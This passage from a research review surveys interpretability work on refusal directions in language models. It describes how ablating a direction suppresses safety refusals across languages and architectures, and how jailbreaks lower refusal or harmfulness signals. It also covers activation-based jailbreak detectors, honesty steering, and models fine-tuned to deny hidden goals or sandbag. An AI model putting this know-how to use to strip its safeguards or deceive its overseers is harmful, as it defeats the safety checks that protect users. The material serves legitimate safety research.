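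The study covered three chat models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, and versions of them the researchers had fine-tuned for both kinds of refusal. At the layer where the knowledge and safety directions were most alike, their cosine similarity was 0.70 to 0.79. That is higher than most of the values for the 11 kinds of non-compliance, possibly because the prompts were better matched. Son and colleagues also report that each direction has a projection of 0.92 to 0.95 on the direction halfway between them, but this follows from the cosine similarities and so adds no evidence.

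Probes transferred better from safety refusals to knowledge refusals than the reverse, a difference that cosine similarity cannot measure because it is symmetric. Probes trained to tell safety refusals from their controls were 80 to 86% accurate on knowledge refusals, but those trained on knowledge refusals were only 58 to 63% accurate on safety refusals, where guessing gives 50%. A probe trained on knowledge refusals may partly learn to recognise invented names, which would not help it with requests for real people's private data.

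Son and colleagues conclude that the decision to refuse forms first and the reason for it is determined in later layers. In support of this, features specific to knowledge or safety stood out mainly in the upper layers. But the gap between the probes was already present in early layers, so those layers seem to carry some information about the type of request.

### How many dimensions steering needs

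To measure whether refusal has one direction or several, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, define the steering dimensionality of a behaviour as the smallest number of directions that gives reliable control over it. Control should improve with each direction up to that number and hardly at all beyond it. Adding the directions must induce the behaviour and ablating them must suppress it, and only coherent replies count as successes. For example, if ablating one, two, three and five directions succeeded in 60, 80, 95 and 95% of cases, and addition followed the same pattern, the dimensionality would be three.

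In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B, a single direction had nearly the full effect on safety refusals, even when the prompt also instructed the model to decline harmful requests. The direction was not unique, since different ways of extracting it gave comparable control. These results agree with Arditi and colleagues' finding that one direction is enough to change behaviour, and with Wollschläger and colleagues' finding that several different directions can do so.

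When a prompt told the models to refuse everything, they declined even harmless requests, such as one to compare nuclear fission and fusion. Ablating directions taken from the safety data had little effect on these refusals. Wang and colleagues then extracted up to five directions from pairs of refusing and helpful replies to the same harmless questions. Ablating these directions was ineffective in Llama and made Qwen's replies less coherent.

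The researchers took these directions from the last token of a finished reply, but a model has usually settled whether to refuse by the time it starts writing. They may have measured the content of a refusal and missed its cause, so the result doesn't show that instructed refusal needs more than five dimensions. Still, the safety direction's failure supports the explanation that Llama 2 refused after ablation because a model can follow an instruction to refuse without relying on that direction.

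The 2024 finding is therefore best supported as a claim that moving activations along one well-chosen direction is enough to control safety refusals. It does not extend to every kind of refusal, and the independent directions in Gemma, Qwen and Llama are evidence against refusal being represented in a single dimension. These results may fit together if several signals, such as harm, an unknown name or a missing detail, feed into a largely shared component that makes refusal more likely. Difference-in-means would then pick up this component along with whatever is specific to the prompts. No experiment has yet traced the whole path from these signals to a refusal.

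### Across languages

A direction estimated from English prompts might depend on English wording. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) tested this with prompts in 14 languages, with the words that signal refusal chosen separately for each. According to the summary in Ivanova's *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026), removing the English direction suppressed refusal almost completely in the other languages. Directions from German, Chinese and Thai also transferred, with compliance close to or above 90%. The directions were roughly parallel across languages. Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language in the set, and the model already complied with many harmful requests in it.

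Ivanova added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, using Qwen2.5 14B and machine translations that she checked by hand. Without any intervention, the model complied with 5% of harmful requests in English, 25% in Belarusian, 88% in Bashkir and 92% in Tajik. High starting values make an ablation look successful even if it does nothing, so she measured what share of the remaining refusals it removed:

effect = (compliance after − compliance before) / (1 − compliance before)

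Removing the English direction raised compliance in Belarusian from 24% to 99%, an effect of about 0.99 (the 75-point rise divided by the 76 points possible). Removing the Belarusian direction also raised compliance in English. Removing the Bashkir direction left compliance in English almost unchanged, at 6%, and lowered it in Bashkir to about 72%, an effect of −1.30. Removing the Tajik direction had no effect in Tajik. This is not surprising, because a contrast between harmful and harmless prompts can hardly contain a refusal signal if the model answers nearly all of both.

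Adding the English direction reduced compliance to 1% in Belarusian but only to 41% in Bashkir and 43% in Tajik. So the direction still had some effect in languages where the model rarely refused, but it did not restore the level of refusal seen in English.

*Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) examined why refusals fail in languages with less training data, testing three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters in 18 languages. Llama 3.1 8B complied with about 8% of translated harmful requests in the languages with the most training data and with more than 70% in those with less. In languages such as Hindi and Turkish, a linear probe could still recognise harmful requests with an AUROC of at least 0.85, but the activations often did not reach far enough along the English refusal direction. In Yoruba and Zulu, the probe's AUROC fell towards chance in the late layers. Ifebi and colleagues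 infer that the refusal mechanism is intact but often receives too weak a signal. Their evidence is geometric, and intervening to strengthen the signal would test this more directly.

### Across architectures

Arditi and colleagues studied models in which every token passes through the same MLP at each layer. Many recent models instead use a mixture of experts, where each layer has several MLPs and a router sends each token to a few of them. In *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026) found that subtracting a refusal direction makes these models comply with harmful requests too. GPT-OSS 20B, Mixtral 8x7B and OLMoE complied with 65 to 95% of them, depending on the model and system prompt.

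The researchers also computed directions from the output of individual experts. The best of these achieved on average 78% of the full effect when the researchers could choose any layer and token position, but only 54% at the location where the full direction worked best. Experts the router selected unusually often for harmful prompts did not reliably yield good directions. The refusal signal thus seems to be spread unevenly across the network, and a direction in the residual stream combines contributions from many places.

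Unlike mixture-of-experts models, state-space models do not use attention. They pass information from token to token through a running state that each token updates. Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, asked whether Falcon-Mamba, a state-space model with 7 billion parameters, shares a refusal direction with transformers. Two models' activations have no common axes, so the researchers ran both models on the same prompts and fitted a map from one space to the other. In the strictest version, the map could only rotate the space, so it could not construct a new direction to suit the target.

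A harm probe trained on a transformer and rotated into Falcon-Mamba separated harmful from harmless prompts perfectly. When the hardest category of prompts was absent from the training data, the rotated probe's AUROC on that category was 0.75, compared with 0.78 for Falcon-Mamba's own probe. A rotation fitted on mismatched prompts gave 0.33. In six transfers of refusal directions between models, removing the transferred direction increased compliance about as much as removing the model's own, and much more than removing a random direction. The effect was weaker in RWKV-6, a recurrent model, and at the attention layers of Zamba2, which combines attention with a state-space design.

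Bosco and Srinivasan found that directions estimated from what a layer newly writes could control refusal, while those estimated from the accumulated residual stream made the output degenerate, even in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. But the 2024 experiments successfully used directions estimated in the residual stream. Differences in layer and steering strength may explain the conflict. The probe results also concern harm more directly than refusal, so these architectures may mainly share a way of representing harmful requests.

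## What jailbreaks do to the refusal signal

If refusal depends on how far an activation extends along one direction, measuring that distance can help explain how jailbreaks work. Researchers can run a model on a harmful request with and without a jailbreak and compare the activations' projections onto the refusal direction. A lower projection with the jailbreak would suggest that it stops the usual refusal signal from forming. If the projection stays the same, the jailbreak must work some other way.

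### One suffix in one small model

Arditi and colleagues studied one adversarial suffix, a string of mostly meaningless text that makes a model comply with the harmful request before it. The suffix works on Qwen 1.8B Chat, and they tested it with 128 harmful requests that the model normally refuses. They ran each request unaltered, with the suffix, and with a random string of the same length. The random strings controlled for the possibility that adding any text weakens refusal.

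For unaltered harmful requests, activations at the last token of the prompt had a high cosine similarity with the refusal direction. The similarity stayed high when random strings were appended, but the adversarial suffix lowered it to about the level of harmless requests.

The researchers then looked for the parts of the network responsible. Because an activation x is a sum of contributions, its projection on the unit vector u splits into one part for each:

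u · x = u · (starting vector) + u · (output of component 1) + u · (output of component 2) + …

Each term is one component's direct contribution. Suppose eight attention heads together contribute 6 to a projection of 8. If a suffix reduces their contribution to 1, the projection drops to 3 unless other components compensate.

Arditi and colleagues picked the eight attention heads that contributed most to the refusal signal on harmful requests. The adversarial suffix greatly reduced their contribution. These heads normally attend to the words of the request, but they attended to the suffix when it was present. This would explain the weaker signal, because information about the request can reach the last token only through attention.

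The analysis covers one model and one suffix, and the paper doesn't claim to give a complete explanation. It measures attention but doesn't intervene on it. If restoring the heads' normal attention brought refusal back, that would be better evidence that the shift causes the jailbreak. The 2023 experiments on Llama 2 are a reason for caution, because that model still refused after six important heads were disabled. In Qwen, however, the whole projection fell, so other components did not make up for the loss.

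### An apparent conflict

An earlier experiment seemed to show the opposite. In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) estimated a harmfulness direction in Vicuna 13B from 64 harmful and 64 harmless instructions. The direction classified more than 90% of new instructions correctly. With an adversarial suffix added, the model refused only 16% of harmful instructions, but the direction still separated harmful from harmless ones with over 90% accuracy. The same was true for a hand-written jailbreak. The researchers concluded that the model still represented the instructions as harmful and complied for some other reason.

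The two studies measured different quantities. Zou and colleagues report accuracy, which can remain high while the signal weakens. Suppose harmful requests have an average projection of 10 and harmless ones 0, and a classifier has a threshold of 5. A suffix that lowers the harmful average to 6 can leave the classifier's accuracy unchanged, but 6 may be too low to trigger a refusal. The difference in measurement can't be the whole explanation, because in Qwen the signal fell to about the level of harmless requests, where no threshold would separate the two groups well.

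The models also differed, and their directions may represent different properties. If a model represents harmfulness separately from refusal, a suffix could suppress one without changing the other.

### Harmfulness and refusal at different tokens

Zhao and colleagues tested this possibility in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, using Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B. To separate harmfulness from refusal, they collected harmful requests that the models answered and harmless ones that the models refused, such as a question about how to "strangle" financial options. The 2024 data contained almost no such requests.

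They computed two average activations at each layer, one for refused harmful requests and one for answered harmless requests. They then scored each mismatched request by which average its activation h was closer to:

s = cos(h, average for refused harmful) − cos(h, average for answered harmless)

If the cosine similarities are 0.7 and 0.5, for example, s is 0.2, and the request belongs with the refused harmful ones. The result depended on where the researchers read the activation:

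| Request | At the last token of the request | At the last template token |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, but answered | close to refused harmful requests | close to answered harmless requests |
| Harmless, but refused | close to answered harmless requests | close to refused harmful requests |

At the end of the request, activations grouped by harmfulness. After the template tokens, which come between the request and the reply, they grouped by what the model was about to do. The template tokens also seem to affect refusal. When the researchers left them out, refusal of harmful requests fell from 96% to 59% in Llama 3 and by about 15 to 17 percentage points in the other two models.

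Zhao and colleagues could not separate the two signals by steering alone, because adding either direction can make a model refuse. In Llama 3, adding the harmfulness direction made the model refuse up to 94% of harmless requests, and adding the refusal direction up to 100%. They designed a task in which the two directions should have opposite effects. After each request, they asked whether it could cause harm and told the model to reply "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. A model that starts to treat a harmless request as harmful should switch from "No" to "Certainly", while one that is only more likely to refuse should keep answering "No".

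The results largely matched this prediction. Adding the harmfulness direction to harmless requests moved the answers towards "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left them at "No". On harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction produced "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not.

The comparison is not perfectly matched. Zhao and colleagues applied the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the question, but applied the refusal direction to the whole input because it had little effect otherwise. The refusal direction could therefore have acted directly on the answer rather than on the model's assessment of the request. The researchers also worded the question differently for different models, since smaller models sometimes ignored it and answered the original request. Still, the experiment is good evidence that the two directions do different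 things.

Harmfulness directions varied more between categories of harm than refusal directions did. In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with those for other categories, while the corresponding figure for refusal directions was 0.89. Subtracting this harmfulness direction made the model deny harm in all the test requests from that category, but subtracting the one for political campaigning did so in only 32% of them. These results fit the idea that several distinct signals feed into a largely shared component that triggers refusal.

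### Which signal a jailbreak lowers

Averaging s over all layers gives each request a harmfulness score at its last token and a refusal score after the template. Zhao and colleagues computed both scores for three types of successful jailbreak. Adversarial suffixes and prompt templates that put the request in a fictional setting generally made the refusal score negative, but the harmfulness score sometimes stayed high. Persuasive rewording sometimes made the harmfulness score negative too, so the model apparently no longer represented the request as harmful.

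This largely resolves the conflict over suffixes. A suffix can suppress refusal, as in Qwen, without erasing the information that Zou and colleagues read from Vicuna. Similarly, the model often complied without a deliberate jailbreak in the languages where Ifebi and colleagues could still detect harmfulness.

Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, found a more varied pattern in Llama 3.1 8B. They measured the two signals for three other jailbreaks at layer 27, where the harmfulness and refusal directions are nearly perpendicular:

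| Type of jailbreak | Harmfulness signal | Refusal signal |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the model a persona | high | low |
| Rewords the request | low | high |
| Presents the request as code | low | low |

The rewording result is surprising because the model complied even though the refusal signal was high. The choice of layer may partly explain this. Layer 27 is in the last fifth of this 32-layer model, a region that Arditi and colleagues excluded from their search because directions there may represent little more than the first words of a reply. Chua and colleagues report consistent patterns in the other layers where the directions separate, but at layer 12 the two nearly coincide. The choice of layer may therefore influence whether a jailbreak appears to affect one signal or both.

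Chua and colleagues also measured the signals while the model was writing its reply, using directions estimated from the first 32 tokens of replies. Both signals were strong with the persona and rewording jailbreaks. With the code jailbreak, they were moderate but still distinct from those for harmless replies. The researchers conclude that the model recognises harmful content as it generates it, but too late to change course, and they base a training method on this finding. The recognition may not be very remarkable, because every token a model writes becomes part of its input, so by then the model is processing openly harmful text instead of a disguised request. The researchers also took each reading at the token where the signal for that type of jailbreak peaked, which tends to give high values.

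### A detector built on the harmfulness signal

If a jailbreak lowers refusal but not harmfulness, the harmfulness signal could reveal it. Zhao and colleagues built a detector called Latent Guard, which flags a request if its harmfulness score is positive. It needs only 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples to compute the averages, and it uses activations that the model produces anyway. They compared it with Llama Guard 3, a separate model with 8 billion parameters that Meta fine-tuned to detect unsafe content. Each cell gives the percentage of correct classifications by Latent Guard, then by Llama Guard 3:

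| Test requests | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful suffix jailbreaks | 100 / 100 | 91.0 / 99.2 | 100 / 97.8 |
| Successful persuasion jailbreaks | 41.6 / 0 | 65.0 / 6.8 | 75.0 / 17.8 |
| Successful template jailbreaks | 100 / 76.0 | 100 / 50.0 | 53.5 / 91.4 |
| Harmful requests answered without a jailbreak | 93.9 / 45.5 | 59.3 / 37.3 | 54.6 / 59.4 |
| Harmless requests that the model refused | 100 / 84.4 | 78.5 / 50.0 | 91.6 / 50.0 |

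Latent Guard did better than Llama Guard 3 in 11 of the 15 comparisons, tied in one and did worse in three. Its largest advantage was on persuasion jailbreaks, though it still missed between a quarter and more than half of them, as one would expect if persuasion sometimes lowers the harmfulness signal itself. The last row is important because a detector that flagged everything would score 100% in the first four. In that row, Latent Guard wrongly flagged between 0 and 21.5% of harmless requests, and Llama Guard 3 between 15.6 and 50%.

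The detector did much worse on unfamiliar data. On ToxicChat, a collection of real user messages, the Qwen2 version caught 34% of unsafe messages and the Llama 3 version 32%, compared with 47% for Llama Guard 3. The Llama 2 version caught 73% but wrongly flagged almost two-thirds of the safe ones. On a moderation dataset from OpenAI, the Qwen2 version detected only 20 to 51% of harmful texts, depending on the category. Adding a small number of examples from the relevant category, such as 50, raised this to between 83 and 95%. A narrow set of examples may generalise poorly because many of these texts are not requests and because the categories of harm differ.

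The harmfulness signal survived one attempt to undo models' safety training. After Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models on 50 to 400 examples of compliance with harmful requests, the models also accepted new harmful requests. The harmfulness scores of those requests barely changed, so Latent Guard would still flag them. This agrees with Arditi's suggestion that base models already have a feature for harm and that safety training connects refusal to it. The fine-tuning seems to have weakened that connection and left the feature intact.

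### Whether different jailbreaks share a mechanism

The jailbreaks that Zhao and Chua studied affected the two signals differently, but they may still share a mechanism. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, looked for one using 26 types of jailbreak and 352 harmful requests. For each type that worked on a given model, they computed a jailbreak vector, the average difference between activations on the same request with and without the jailbreak. Their main analysis used four models and 12 to 14 types per model.

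Within each model, the jailbreak vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.49 to 0.66 with one another. To check that this wasn't just a general tendency of activations to point in similar directions, the researchers also computed a vector for happiness and one for translation into Italian, which did not work as a jailbreak. Both were much less similar to the jailbreak vectors.

They then took 20 successful examples of each jailbreak type and subtracted each type's vector in turn as the model responded. Nearly every vector stopped nearly every type, including vectors computed from adversarial suffixes. This suggests that the types work in partly the same way, since otherwise a vector should only help against its own type.

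To see how much of this was due to harmfulness, Ball and colleagues estimated a harmfulness direction and removed it from each jailbreak vector. Because they had chosen only successful jailbreaks, the success rate without intervention was 100%. After each intervention, it was:

| Model | Full jailbreak vector | Harmfulness removed | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 2.3% | 48.0% | 66.2% |
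| Vicuna 7B | 2.4% | 39.7% | 56.5% |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 0.1% | 29.6% | 61.3% |
| MPT 7B | 4.5% | 6.6% | 71.4% |

In the first three models, the vectors lost much of their effect when the harmfulness component was removed, but still worked better than random ones. In MPT 7B, removing it made almost no difference. The jailbreak vectors therefore share something besides reduced harmfulness that nobody has identified. Some of the effect may come from damage to the model. Subtracting jailbreak vectors lowered Qwen's accuracy on MMLU, a set of exam questions, by 16 percentage points, though the Vicuna models and MPT lost at most 2.8. Random vectors occasionally led to answers that no longer addressed the question, whereas most jailbreak vectors produced a direct refusal.

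Most successful jailbreaks reduced the harmfulness signal, but a larger reduction did not make a jailbreak more effective. One of the two jailbreak types that reduced the signal most succeeded on only 33% of requests in Vicuna 13B. Another type reduced it relatively little in Qwen but succeeded on 96%.

It is also doubtful that this signal represents harmfulness. In the preprint *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024), Ball and colleagues measured it at the tag that marks the end of the instruction, a template token where Zhao and colleagues found that activations group by whether the model refuses. A successful jailbreak should lower a refusal signal whether or not the model still represents the request as harmful. Ball and colleagues were aware of this problem and repeated the analysis with a direction averaged over all tokens of the prompt. They again found reductions, but smaller ones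 in every model except MPT 7B. The safest conclusion is that different jailbreaks produce similar shifts in activations by the time a model is ready to answer, though they may do so through different processes.

### Refusal in multiple-choice tests

Refusal can also disappear because of the format of a test. WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, has 3,668 multiple-choice questions that measure hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) put these questions to Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, both in the original format and as open-ended questions. In the multiple-choice version, they told the models to reply with only the letter of the correct answer.

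The models almost never refused multiple-choice questions, even ones they refused most of the time in open-ended form. They answered those questions correctly about as often as the rest, so whether a model refused a question had little to do with whether it knew the answer.

In Llama, activations at layer 11 had the following average cosine similarities with the refusal direction:

| Input | Cosine similarity |
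|---|---|
| Typical harmful requests | 0.34 |
| Often-refused questions, open-ended | 0.11 to 0.12 |
| The same questions, multiple-choice | about 0.035 |
| Harmless requests | 0.03 |

The multiple-choice versions looked almost harmless along this direction, though even the open-ended versions were far from typical harmful requests. In Qwen, the difference had the same sign but was small and based on few refused questions.

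The instruction to give only a letter seems to matter more than the answer options. With the options but no such instruction, Llama's probability of starting its reply with "I", the first word of nearly all its refusals, was about 0.5 on often-refused questions. Adding the instruction lowered it to about 0.05. Some of this drop would occur even if the internal refusal signal were unchanged, because a model following the instruction has to start with a letter from A to D. The cosine similarities are better evidence of a weaker signal, though the prompts for the two formats also differed in other ways.

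Epifantsev and colleagues tested whether choosing a letter competes with refusing by disabling the ten attention heads in Llama that contributed most to the answer letters. The probability of the correct letter fell from 0.77 to about 0.65, and the probability of "I" rose from less than 0.01 to about 0.05. Disabling random heads in the same layers had almost no effect. This suggests some competition, but most of the refusal did not return in Llama, and none returned in Qwen.

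Whatever the exact mechanism, a multiple-choice score on WMDP is evidence of what a model knows, but it is little evidence of whether the model would refuse the same question from a user. The low refusal rate even helps to measure knowledge, because a refusal could be mistaken for an inability to answer. Epifantsev and colleagues recommend that anyone who cites such scores as evidence of safety also report results on open-ended questions.

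## Steering toward truthful answers and better-placed refusals

Moving a model's activations along a direction can change its answers, so researchers tried to improve answers this way. Steering takes less compute than retraining, and developers can adjust its strength or switch it off. Researchers first tried to make answers more truthful. If a model has the right information but gives a false answer, moving its activations along a truth direction might make it give the right one. Later work applied steering to refusal, where the difficulty is making a model refuse harmful requests more reliably without also making it refuse harmless ones.

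### Shifting attention heads toward truth

*Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) began with a gap in LLaMA-7B's results on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions about popular misconceptions. The best linear probe on the model's activations could tell true answers from false ones with 83.3% accuracy, yet fewer than a third of the model's own answers were true. This suggested that the model had information it wasn't using, although the two figures aren't directly comparable because judging a finished answer is easier than writing one.

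To find where the model holds this information, Li and colleagues turned the benchmark's 817 questions into 5,918 question-answer pairs, each labelled true or false. They ran the model on every pair and recorded each attention head's output at the last token. LLaMA-7B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so they trained 1,024 probes, one per head, to predict the label from that head's output. They trained the probes on four-fifths of the pairs and tested them on the rest. The probes for many heads did no better than guessing, while those for a few heads, mostly in the early and middle layers, did very well.

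The researchers then kept only the most accurate heads, 48 of them in the main experiment. For each head they computed a truth direction θ by difference-in-means, and the standard deviation σ of the head's outputs along that direction. While the model writes, the intervention changes each selected head's output to

output + α σ θ

and repeats this for every token. The factor σ adjusts the shift to how much each head normally varies, and α sets the overall strength. If σ is 0.2 and α is 15, the value used in the main experiment, the output moves by 3 along θ. Fifteen standard deviations is far outside a head's normal range, although each head supplies only a small part of what the residual stream contains. Because the added vector is always the same, a developer can also write it into the model's weights once, and the intervention then costs no extra computing.

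TruthfulQA scores written answers both for truth and for whether they are informative, since a model could avoid every falsehood by replying "I have no comment". The combined score multiplies the two shares. Alpaca and Vicuna are versions of LLaMA that their developers fine-tuned to follow instructions:

| Model | True answers, before and after | Combined score, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 31.6% → 49.1% | 30.5% → 43.5% |
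| Alpaca | 32.7% → 66.6% | 32.5% → 65.1% |
| Vicuna | 55.6% → 88.6% | 51.5% → 74.0% |

The share of informative answers, calculated by dividing the combined score by the share of true answers, fell from about 93% to 84% in Vicuna and from about 97% to 89% in LLaMA-7B. As α increased, the model more often replied that it had no comment, so the combined score rose and then fell. Li and colleagues concluded that the right strength depends on how much a user minds false answers compared with unhelpful ones.

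The intervention also made the models worse at predicting ordinary web text. Vicuna's loss rose from 2.63 to 3.36, which on the usual natural-log scale means it gave the correct next token about half the probability it had before. The paper describes such increases as relatively low.

Even then, prompting alone produced a higher combined score than the intervention alone. LLaMA-7B scored 49.5% when its prompt contained questions with correct answers, 43.5% with the intervention, and 51.4% with both. On the multiple-choice version of the test, where the model only has to give the true answer the highest probability, the intervention raised accuracy from 25.7% to just 25.9%.

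The choice of direction mattered more than the probes' accuracy would suggest. In a separate comparison on LLaMA-7B, the difference-in-means direction gave a combined score of 42.3%, while the probe's weights gave 34.8%, the direction from contrast-consistent search 33.4% and a random direction 31.2%. Marks and Tegmark later found a similar advantage for difference-in-means when they changed a model's verdicts on translations. Selecting heads also helped, since shifting all of them gave at most 35.4%.

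Li and colleagues also applied the shifts fitted on TruthfulQA to three other question sets. Accuracy rose from 46.6% to 51.3% on real search queries, from 89.6% to 91.1% on trivia and from 35.7% to 40.2% on exam questions. These gains are small, but they make it less likely that the shifts fit only the style of one benchmark. All of these results are for small models from early 2023, and Li and colleagues did not claim that the method came close to ensuring truthful answers.

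### A direction for honesty

Steering a model toward truth can only help where the model has the right information. Zou and colleagues were more interested in cases where a model says something it doesn't believe, so in *Representation Engineering* they looked for a direction that represents honesty.

They took true statements from Azaria and Mitchell's dataset and gave each one to the model twice, once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be dishonest. They cut the statement off after each token and recorded the activation at that point. The statement is the same in both versions, so the difference between the two activations should come from the instruction. They used the first principal component of these differences as the honesty direction. They could then use it to tell, with over 90% accuracy, which instruction the model had received for new statements.

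Adding the direction made a model name the highest mountain correctly even though the prompt told it to lie. Subtracting it made a model that had been answering honestly claim that the highest mountain was in the United States. Each result is a single example, so neither shows how often steering works. The direction might track the instruction to be dishonest rather than an intention to mislead, since a model that lies when told to is doing what the prompt asks. Zou and colleagues did see a contrast along the direction in two scenarios that gave the model a reason to lie but no instruction to, which is some evidence against this reading.

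They then used TruthfulQA to measure how much steering helps. For this test, they estimated directions from ordinary requests to a chat model, combined with an instruction to give a truthful or an untruthful answer. The accuracy of two Llama 2 chat models on the multiple-choice questions was:

| Method | 7B | 13B |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 31.0% | 35.9% |
| Fixed direction | 34.1% | 42.4% |
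| Contrast vector | 47.9% | 54.0% |
| Fine-tuned adapters | 42.3% | 47.5% |

A contrast vector is computed separately for each question. The method runs the question with both instructions and steers by the difference, which takes more than three times as much computing. The adapters are small additional matrices that the researchers trained to reproduce steered activations, so the model needs no intervention when it answers. The fixed direction, the simplest of the three methods and the closest to a single "honesty dial", improved accuracy the least.

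Zou and colleagues attributed the low scores without intervention largely to dishonesty, because the models seemed to represent the right answers internally. However, TruthfulQA measures only whether answers are correct. A higher score after steering could therefore mean that the model became more honest or that it became better at using what it knows.

### How honesty steering compares with simpler methods

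*The MASK Benchmark* (2025) addresses this problem by measuring honesty separately from accuracy. It pressures a model to lie, for instance by casting it as a campaign worker who has to defend a politician's record, and checks whether the model contradicts the belief it states without that pressure. Larger models had more accurate beliefs on this test but were not more honest.

Steering does well on MASK compared with no steering. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that three steering methods raised Llama 3.3 70B's rate of honest answers from 53.6% to between 75.5% and 81.2%. The gains were largest for facts from the model's training or the prompt, and smaller for questions less similar to the data used to find the directions, such as those about statistics.

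How steering is spread across a network's layers also matters. In *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models*, Góral, Winkels and Basart (2025) varied the strength from layer to layer along a bell curve, and compared this with steering at one layer and with no steering. The bell curve made answers more honest than either alternative in six of the seven models they tested. In two models, it also beat even and random distributions of the same total strength across the layers.

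In *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) made a more demanding comparison, testing several ways of making Anthropic's Claude models honest in five settings. In two settings, they pressured a released model with MASK prompts or with questions in which the user announced a harmful purpose, which led the model to choose the wrong answer. In the other three, they used models fine-tuned to deny a secret instruction, to deny a hidden goal, or to do mathematics badly unless the prompt contained a password. None of the techniques could use labelled examples from these settings, because such labels would not exist in the cases where honesty matters most.

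Without any intervention, the models were honest 27% of the time on average. Fine-tuning on examples of honest replies to prompts that encourage deception raised this to 52%, and adding a prompt that asks for honesty raised it to 65%. Honesty steering also helped, but less than simple prompting and fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on honest replies while steering it toward dishonesty, hoping it would learn to compensate and become especially honest once the steering stopped. This worked no better than prompting.

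Steering helped even less when the researchers asked a model to judge whether its own earlier statements were false. The unsteered model had an average AUROC of 0.82, but honesty steering lowered it to 0.54, close to guessing. Steering a model toward honest replies apparently doesn't improve its judgement of the statements it reads, and may well make it worse.

The comparison may have been unfair to steering. Wang and colleagues estimated their steering direction from a single pair of replies, one that confessed to a harmful goal and one that denied it, whereas their fine-tuning data came from about 10,000 prompts. They warn that a technique with poor results might do better with further development.

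A later study makes a lack of data a less likely explanation. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) estimated one honesty direction from a single pair of replies and a second by difference-in-means from a larger dataset of the kind used to fit truth probes. The two directions worked about equally well.

Casademunt and colleagues also avoided training models to lie for the experiment by using Qwen3 models, whose Chinese developers had trained them to censor topics such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. The models often say false things about these topics but occasionally answer correctly, so they must have some of the relevant knowledge. The researchers checked answers to 90 questions on these topics against a list of over 1,500 facts. The most reliable ways to get true answers were to put 16 truthful answers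 to unrelated questions in the prompt, to fine-tune the model on general examples of honesty, and to have it continue plain text outside the usual chat format. Steering was less reliable, and no method eliminated false answers.

The researchers also tested models with the refusal direction removed, since the censored models often decline to answer. They expected this to help much less with their own questions than with questions a model always refuses. They had selected their questions because the models often answered them falsely, and a model that no longer refuses can still give a false answer.

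The case for honesty steering has weakened since 2023. Zou and colleagues had found that telling a model to be truthful did not raise its accuracy on TruthfulQA, which made steering look attractive. In the later tests, prompting worked better than steering. Both the models and the tasks had changed, so it is unclear how much of the difference in results is due to newer models following instructions better.

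### Making a refusal depend on the request

Steering with a refusal direction can make a model refuse harmless requests, because adding the same vector to every activation raises every request's projection onto that direction by the same amount. Suppose a model refuses when the projection exceeds 5, a disguised harmful request has a projection of 3, and a harmless request has a projection of 0. Adding 6 raises these projections to 9 and 6, so the model refuses both requests. Adding 3 would make it refuse only the harmful request, but the projections of real harmful and harmless requests overlap, so no single amount is right for all of them.

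Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2025), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, solve this with two vectors. A behaviour vector v induces refusal when added, like the refusal direction. A condition vector c detects a kind of request, for instance harmful ones. The model's activation h becomes

h + α v, if the request meets the condition

h, if it does not

The method checks the condition by projecting h onto c and computing the cosine similarity between h and this projection. If c is (1, 0) and h is (3, 4), the projection is (3, 0) and the similarity is 3/5, or 0.6. With a threshold of 0.5, the method would add the behaviour vector. An activation of (−3, 4) also gives 0.6, because its projection changes sign too, to (−3, 0). The score therefore measures how closely h aligns with the line through c, in either direction.

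Harmful requests can score lower than harmless ones, so Lee and colleagues use an automatic search to find which layer and threshold best separate the two groups, and whether to steer when the score is above or below that threshold. In Hermes 2 Pro, a model with 8 billion parameters, the best rule was to add the behaviour vector if the score at layer 7 was below 0.048.

The two vectors come from different data. For the behaviour vector, the researchers combined 100 ordinary instructions with 100 typical openings of refusals and of helpful replies, giving 10,000 pairs. Both sides of a pair have the same harmless instruction, so the vector should reflect refusal rather than the topic. For the condition vector, they compared 4,050 harmful prompts in 45 categories, written by a language model, with harmless prompts. The method in effect separates detecting harm from deciding to refuse, much as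 Zhao and colleagues later found that models do themselves.

Lee and colleagues tested the method on seven models with 450 harmful and 500 harmless prompts not used in the fitting. Plain addition made the models refuse more of both kinds. Conditional steering increased refusals of harmful prompts and left the refusal rate for harmless ones largely unchanged. In one example, a small Qwen model with plain addition declined to name two countries that use the euro. With conditional steering it answered, but wrongly listed the European Union as the first country.

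Developers can also reverse a condition or combine several. Applying the behaviour vector whenever a request does not concern legal advice produces a legal assistant that declines everything else. A combined rule might trigger a refusal if a request involves either adult content or social stereotypes. Changing the threshold makes the model stricter or more permissive.

### What the detector contributes

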